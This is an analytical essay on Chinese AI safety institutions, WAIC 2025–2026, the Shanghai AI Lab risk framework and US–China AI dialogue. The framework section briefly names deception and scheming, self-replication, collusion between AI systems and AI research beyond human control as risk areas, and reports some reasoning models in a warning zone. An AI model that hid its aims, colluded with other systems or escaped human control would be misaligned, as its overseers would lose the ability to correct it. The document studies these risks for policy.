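At the 2025 conference, CnAISDA, the Chinese coalition launched in Paris that February, organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety. Concordia AI called it WAIC's first main forum or plenary to focus explicitly on safety, though one of the three main forums in 2024 had dealt with global AI governance.

Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under China's economic planning agency, said in a speech that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". No official had publicly confirmed that support before. In another speech, Yu Xiaohui, head of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), warned that people could use advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. CAICT tests models and drafts standards, so his view of the risks may affect what Chinese companies have to check.

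The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals. The text, in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls AI "an international public good". Its safety proposals include emergency response, sharing threat information, safety guidelines for open-source developers, and testing platforms whose results other countries would accept. The platforms would save companies from repeating tests in every market, but governments would have to trust each other's laboratories. Concordia AI doubted the plan's practical effect because it was issued in the conference's name rather than the central government's, and no body was responsible for carrying it out.

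A closed workshop beside the conference dealt in more detail with early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes hosted it under the Chatham House Rule. The participants came from four continents and included people from AI companies. They discussed a gap in preparation for cases where a model in one country begins to cause serious harm elsewhere. Officials need to arrange beforehand whom to call and what information to pass on.

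### Xi Jinping's speech

China's premier, Li Qiang, opened WAIC in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping came in person for the first time and gave the keynote. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, asked other countries to keep AI development open, strengthen awareness of risk, respect different cultures and improve global governance. On risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "is always under human control". He also said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

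Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina collection, identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. She cautioned that "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she saw no clear sign that China's leaders fear the same failures as Western safety researchers. Xi did distinguish "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may mean he was thinking of flaws in the models themselves.

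The English summary of the speech from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the passage on human control but leaves out the sentence about loss of control. The omission need not be deliberate, since summaries always leave things out, but an official who read only the summary would not learn that Xi had raised the subject.

Two attendees came away with different impressions of how far this concern had spread. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo called the safety passage "groundbreaking" and described a fast-growing network of Chinese institutions that evaluate models. Alvin Wang Graylin found that leading Chinese developers mostly treated safety as obeying the rules, and that regulators cared mainly about politically sensitive content. They can both be right, because Triolo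 was describing research institutes, while Graylin was describing companies and regulators. Graylin's account of the regulators may already need revising, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

### The new organisation in Shanghai

Xi also celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that Li had proposed at WAIC a year earlier. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its members include Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Russia, Serbia and South Africa, but no major Western democracy.

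Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 members as countries of the Global South, though the term does not usually include Russia. A Chinese official told the institute privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly with more Global South countries.

The Chinese government gave the new body, WAICO, three aims in 2025: cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI, and coordinated governance. The promises Xi made alongside the launch mostly concern access. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places, build AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and help 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Thome found little public information about what WAICO will do. Safety could come under coordinated governance, but so far the organisation has offered little to safety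 researchers.

### Agents, cyberattacks and a closed evening

By 2026, speakers at the safety sessions were paying less attention to harmful text and more to AI agents, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told the magazine that many experts feared threats were developing faster than society's defences, especially where powerful models could help attack critical infrastructure. The IDAIS signatories had written something similar in London three months before. At the forums Sacks attended, speakers also asked whether agents should have legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers.

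Concordia AI renamed its own event the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. Bengio, Nelson, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, discussed open-weight models, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

CnAISDA followed its 2025 public plenary with a closed evening dialogue on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people attended, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), an account from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, one of the hosts. They included members of delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Because serving officials took part, the evening was closer to track 1.5 than to a purely academic workshop.

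Yao opened by naming three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. Researchers then presented safety tests and a scale for rating how well an organisation manages safety. In the open discussion, participants discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what AI safety institutes should do. The account records no agreement. For a foreign researcher, an evening like this is probably more useful than attending the opening ceremony, because the people who write Chinese safety tests are there to answer questions.

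### The 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen introduced his "45-degree law" at WAIC in 2024. Under this law, an AI system's safety should increase as much as its capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Wang Yingchun, a colleague at Shanghai AI Lab, described this at Concordia AI's forum as a ratio of about one to one.

The law is easy to remember and hard to object to as a principle, but compliance is hard to measure because the slope of a line depends on the units, and there is no agreed unit for either quantity. A developer could therefore satisfy the law by choosing convenient scales. Zhou suggested adding yellow lines as warnings and red lines as limits, which gives testers something more definite to look for.

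The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which his laboratory wrote with Concordia AI and released at WAIC in 2025, builds on that suggestion. It takes a developer of general-purpose models from identifying risks and setting thresholds through testing to reducing the risks and deciding who is responsible. The framework covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
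- AI research that proceeds without human control
- deception and scheming, in which a model hides what it is doing to pursue its own ends
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

All five red lines from the IDAIS meeting in Beijing have some counterpart here, though power seeking has no area of its own. Persuasion and collusion are also included, although they were not among the red lines.

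For each area, analysts consider where someone deploys the model, where the threat comes from and which of the model's abilities make the harm possible. A model that is good at hacking is more dangerous with an internet connection and a criminal user than in a sealed laboratory. The analysts then place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, a developer can release it with routine monitoring. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release. If it crosses the red line, the developer suspends development or deployment.

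### Eighteen models tested

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the scheme to 18 leading models. None crossed a red line. All stayed in the green zone for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were also in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were in the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they could change people's views effectively. The researchers could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said they would need more detailed study to be sure.

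This goes further than the IDAIS statements by showing which dangers the testers looked for and how the models performed. But the reassuring result on cyberattacks looked outdated by April 2026, when the IDAIS signatories issued their warning in London. Such tests need repeating every few months to be of much use.

Concordia AI built its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to fill a gap between companies' own reports, which follow no common standard, and outside tests that happen only once. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes an early version that tracked cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks across 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Concordia AI launched a second version at WAIC on 19 July 2026.

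Concordia AI's recent findings are less comforting than the laboratory's 2025 results. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. An index depends on the tests and weights its makers choose, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

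Shanghai AI Lab also has a conflict of interest, since it builds models and may judge those of its competitors. Other companies can ignore the red lines it sets, and Triolo found little public evidence that the lab has legal power to see unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that a poor result would automatically affect a regulator's decision.

### What the companies promised

Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and advance research on the safety of the most powerful systems. At the 2025 plenary, CnAISDA released a revised version that added commitments to do more work on misuse in high-risk settings and to take part in international discussions. By then there were 22 signatories. The new ones, Honor, Vivo,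 ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, are known for phones, telecoms equipment and cybersecurity rather than for leading AI models, so the longer list is little evidence that the most dangerous systems are safer.

CAICT had also collected 43 examples of how companies put the promises into practice. Concordia AI found these fairly generic, with no detailed insight into any one company's practices. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from them whether a signatory has kept its promises.

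An earlier set of commitments, made by leading AI companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, is easier to check. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, describing which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing one. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI, also Chinese, joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese. The list also omits non-Chinese signatories such as Mistral, IBM and Samsung, so failure to publish is not unique to Chinese companies.

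The position seems to have changed little by the summer of 2026. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had published and updated fuller frameworks. It also criticizes these frameworks for having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Two years after Seoul, the Chinese signatories had apparently still not met even the basic requirement of publishing a framework.

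Chinese developers have since taken some practical steps. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. Such measures may reduce risk more than a document would, but unless companies publish their thresholds, outsiders cannot know when they would hold a model back.

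## The case for and against these meetings

CnAISDA, which organised the safety plenary in 2025, is also the best-documented case of foreign contact helping to build a safety institution in China. Singer and colleagues traced its origins for the Carnegie Endowment, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

### How foreign contact fed into CnAISDA

A small group of Chinese scientists was already worried about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s, and in 2021 China's science ministry published ethical norms requiring that AI stay under human control. In 2023 the group became much better connected abroad. Some of its members signed an American non-profit's one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and in October some signed the first IDAIS statement. The next month China took part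 in Britain's summit at Bletchley Park, where the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, which gave Chinese experts a model to copy.

The idea of a Chinese institute came up publicly in June 2024 at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre. Several Chinese panellists welcomed it after remarks by Max Tegmark, a US-based researcher. In July the Communist Party's leaders set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to bid for the role, and some put up websites claiming they already had it. No single group had to be chosen, because CnAISDA brought many of the main institutions together in a coalition.

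CnAISDA's launch document calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic risks. The year before, IDAIS signatories had asked for red lines in Beijing and early-warning thresholds in Venice. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who helped build CnAISDA, had both signed IDAIS statements. Ideas from the dialogues therefore reached a Chinese institution, though they seem to have come through people who already believed in them.

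It is much harder to show that China would have had no such body without these contacts. Ten jurisdictions had launched safety institutes by February 2025, and a government that wanted to join them had an obvious reason to set one up. Singer and colleagues think Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Their account also makes the Bletchley summit, an official event, look more important than IDAIS. One of the three, Oliver Guest, co-wrote the handbook for organisers of AI safety dialogues, so he had some stake in finding that dialogue works.

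The result was also modest. In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research team or budget, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 people. Some of CnAISDA's member institutions test AI models, but CnAISDA itself mostly represents China abroad.

### The official talks of 2026

Supporters of track two mainly hope to change what governments do. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called one of the three most important achievements of the visit, according to Concordia AI. The two governments described its purpose differently. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes Bessent as wanting a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China's foreign ministry spoke of human civilisation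 and the common welfare.

On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents, and he kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). By the next day, Beijing had not said whether it accepted. China's commerce ministry soon confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

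Beijing accepted within the week. During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold the next round of the dialogue in November (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

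Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation, which widens the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In early December it was still unclear whether the November round had taken place or whether the incident channel worked. The presidents expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

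Unofficial meetings had already covered much of this agenda. The closed workshop held alongside WAIC in 2025 dealt with crisis contacts, and Xiao Qian's list of topics before the May summit included incident communication and safety evaluation. The timing therefore fits the claim that track two talks helped prepare the agenda.

The channel has other possible explanations. Hotlines are an old idea from nuclear diplomacy, and officials had little need for professors to suggest one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the September agreement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. A memo or an official's statement that the proposal came from a dialogue would be better evidence, but neither government credited a dialogue when announcing the channel.

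The failure of the Geneva talks in 2024 counts against the stronger claims for track two. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Unofficial talks should be good at catching this kind of misunderstanding, but the two delegations still arrived with different expectations, even though the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had by then run for more than four years and IDAIS had met twice.

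A more modest case for the meetings does not depend on who thought of the hotline. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. An alert about a misbehaving model will be technical, and the official who receives it will probably phone an expert. It would help if that expert already knew how the other country's laboratories test their models and what they mean by terms such as "loss of control".

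### Prestige and sincerity

Beijing may welcome foreign scientists mainly because they make China look like a leader. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's collection on the 2026 conference, calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies had little success, though she finds this offer more attractive than most. Participants in the July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments.

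Thome makes a similar argument about WAIC, which she thinks has grown from a showcase for domestic policy into a vehicle for China's global ambitions. The organisers claim that its online audience rose from about 253 million in 2020 to more than 2 billion in 2024. The second figure is hard to believe as a count of individual people, but it shows that the organisers want to boast about the size of their audience. A Turing Award winner who gives a keynote on safety adds to the conference's prestige regardless of what he says.

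Ambiguous vocabulary adds to the doubt. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute has pointed out that "control" can mean political control in Chinese policy. She adds that an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, leaned towards a broad idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power. Under that definition, officials could describe censoring a chatbot as AI safety. Singer and colleagues found a smaller sign of the same flexibility in CnAISDA's name, which puts safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

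Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group nonetheless thinks Chinese leaders now give safety more attention. They used to leave it to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing. Xi gave it a prominent place at WAIC, and had dwelt on it a few days earlier at a national science conference. Lu thinks the dangers of advanced models seemed remote to Chinese officials while Chinese models lagged behind, and seem less remote now that those models are close to the frontier. That progress would produce real concern without any help from foreign scientists.

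Two other statements support her reading. In January 2026 Xi warned about loss of control at a Politburo study session, during a general discussion of future technologies. His audience was the party leadership, so he had less reason to perform for foreigners, although the party does publish summaries of these sessions. Yao also told the WAIC audience in 2024, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated", which is an odd remark to make at a trade fair if he wanted to flatter the host. But Yao speaks for himself, and his sincerity does not prove that the government is sincere.

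A government can want prestige and fear an accident at the same time, so asking what Beijing will give up is probably more useful than looking for a single motive. Schaefer expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. If regulators held back a leading Chinese model because it failed a loss-of-control test, that would be much better evidence of the state's commitment to safety than another speech. For now, a visiting researcher can reasonably assume that many of the Chinese scientists are sincere and that the state's commitment is unproven. A researcher uneasy about lending the state prestige can skip the main stage and attend the closed workshops.

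Some in China also suspect American motives. Kimmel mentions a Chinese state-media article that accuses the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. An American who wants both to limit dangerous models and to stop China from buying chips may look no more sincere to a Chinese official than WAICO looks to Washington.

### Leakage

American policymakers also worry that safety cooperation could help China build better AI. The concern is reasonable, because safety research and capability research overlap. Training a model on human ratings of its answers began partly as a way to make AI follow people's wishes, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Sharing test methods can spread know-how too, because testers must draw out a model's best performance to find out whether it is dangerous, and another laboratory can use the same techniques to improve its own model's performance.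 A frank account of where a company's safeguards fail also helps anyone trying to get past them.

The worry is greater with Shanghai AI Lab because it builds large models as well as studying their safety. A visitor who explains a training method to its safety researchers cannot know whether their colleagues will use it to make a stronger model. Chinese visitors to Anthropic or Google DeepMind would face the same problem, and Arcesati sees signs that Beijing is increasingly worried about know-how leaving China.

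The risk depends heavily on the topic. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui, Thurnherr and colleagues (2025) ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They conclude that methods for verifying claims about AI systems, and shared protocols, may be suitable areas for cooperation. Saad Siddiqui works for SAIF and his co-author Yoshua Bengio convenes IDAIS, so they are not neutral about whether safe topics exist. Their three questions are still useful for deciding which topics to discuss.

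A shared form for reporting AI incidents would be relatively safe. The two countries would agree on which incidents count as serious, how quickly to report them, and which facts to include, such as what the system did and whether it is still running. No one would have to hand over a model or explain how they trained it. A report could still reveal sensitive information, such as how a model broke into a bank, but the form could leave out the method until the bank has fixed the vulnerability.

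A joint test of how well models can hack would be much riskier. The testers would need realistic targets, software tools for the model and instructions that bring out its full ability. If the partners share all of these, each gets something close to an attack kit and a measure of how good the other's models are. They could reduce the danger by agreeing on how to report results and then testing separately at home, which is roughly what Matt Sheehan meant by "safety in parallel" at Concordia AI's forum.

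*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* scores subjects for common ground. A subject can score well and still be unwise to discuss in technical detail. Organisers can easily overlook this, so they need to check separately whether discussing a subject could leak sensitive information.

Former US officials reply in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that safety talks also give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were defending official talks, but the point applies to unofficial ones, where people may speak more freely. It will not persuade everyone, because the Chinese can learn about American vulnerabilities in the same way. Which side gains more depends on who attends and how careful they are. Western AI developers are almost absent from the first four lists of IDAIS signatories,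 which suggests that few people at those meetings had Western trade secrets to give away. The critics also explain how a leak could happen but do not point to a documented leak from one of these meetings.

Some in Washington fear instead that China will demand advanced chips in exchange for cooperating on safety. The Chinese delegation showed interest in export controls at Geneva, which gives this fear some basis. Domino Theory found American experts split over whether a safety dialogue would require looser controls or tighter ones. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* cites Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants a safety agreement that puts some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. So far the talks have not won China any visible relief from the controls. The US Commerce Department tightened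 its chip rules again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

### Risks to the people who go

For an individual researcher, the legal risk starts with the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled goods, software or technology. The department added BAAI in March 2025, a year after two of BAAI's leaders, Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun, signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing. BAAI also belongs to CnAISDA, and Singer and colleagues warn that the listing could make it harder for Americans to deal with the coalition's members. Other countries have more freedom, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

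The listing does not make it illegal to talk to people from BAAI or sign a statement with them. US export rules have long exempted published information, and they treat a talk at a conference open to the interested public as published. This protects a speaker at a public WAIC forum better than a guest at a closed workshop, where sharing an unpublished technical detail could count as an export. The Chatham House Rule protects only the identity of those present and does not change what they may lawfully disclose.

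Chinese participants face pressure from their own government. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained there. IDAIS has never met in the United States, and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have used neutral countries. Chinese scientists who say something unwelcome abroad may well run a greater risk than their American counterparts, because they must return to universities whose presidents are generally party officials.

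Westerners who travel to China also have practical worries. The US State Department has warned that Chinese authorities may use exit bans to stop people from leaving the country, and that computers left in hotel rooms may be searched. Many American universities lend staff a clean laptop for such trips, so that a search or a hack exposes little. Travellers can also leave unpublished work at home, avoid logging in to their main accounts, and ask their employer's export-control office to review their slides.

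The effect on careers is harder to manage. Applicants for an American security clearance must list their foreign travel and their close or continuing foreign contacts over the previous seven years. One trip to Shanghai does not disqualify anybody, but regular contact with people at Chinese state laboratories can mean more questions and a longer wait. This matters little to a famous professor with no plans to join the government. It mostly affects young researchers, like those who presented at the Fudan workshop, who may not yet know whether they will want a government job. They would be wise to keep a record from the start of whom they met, who paid and what they discussed, and to talk to someone who has been through the clearance process before accepting a long stay in China.
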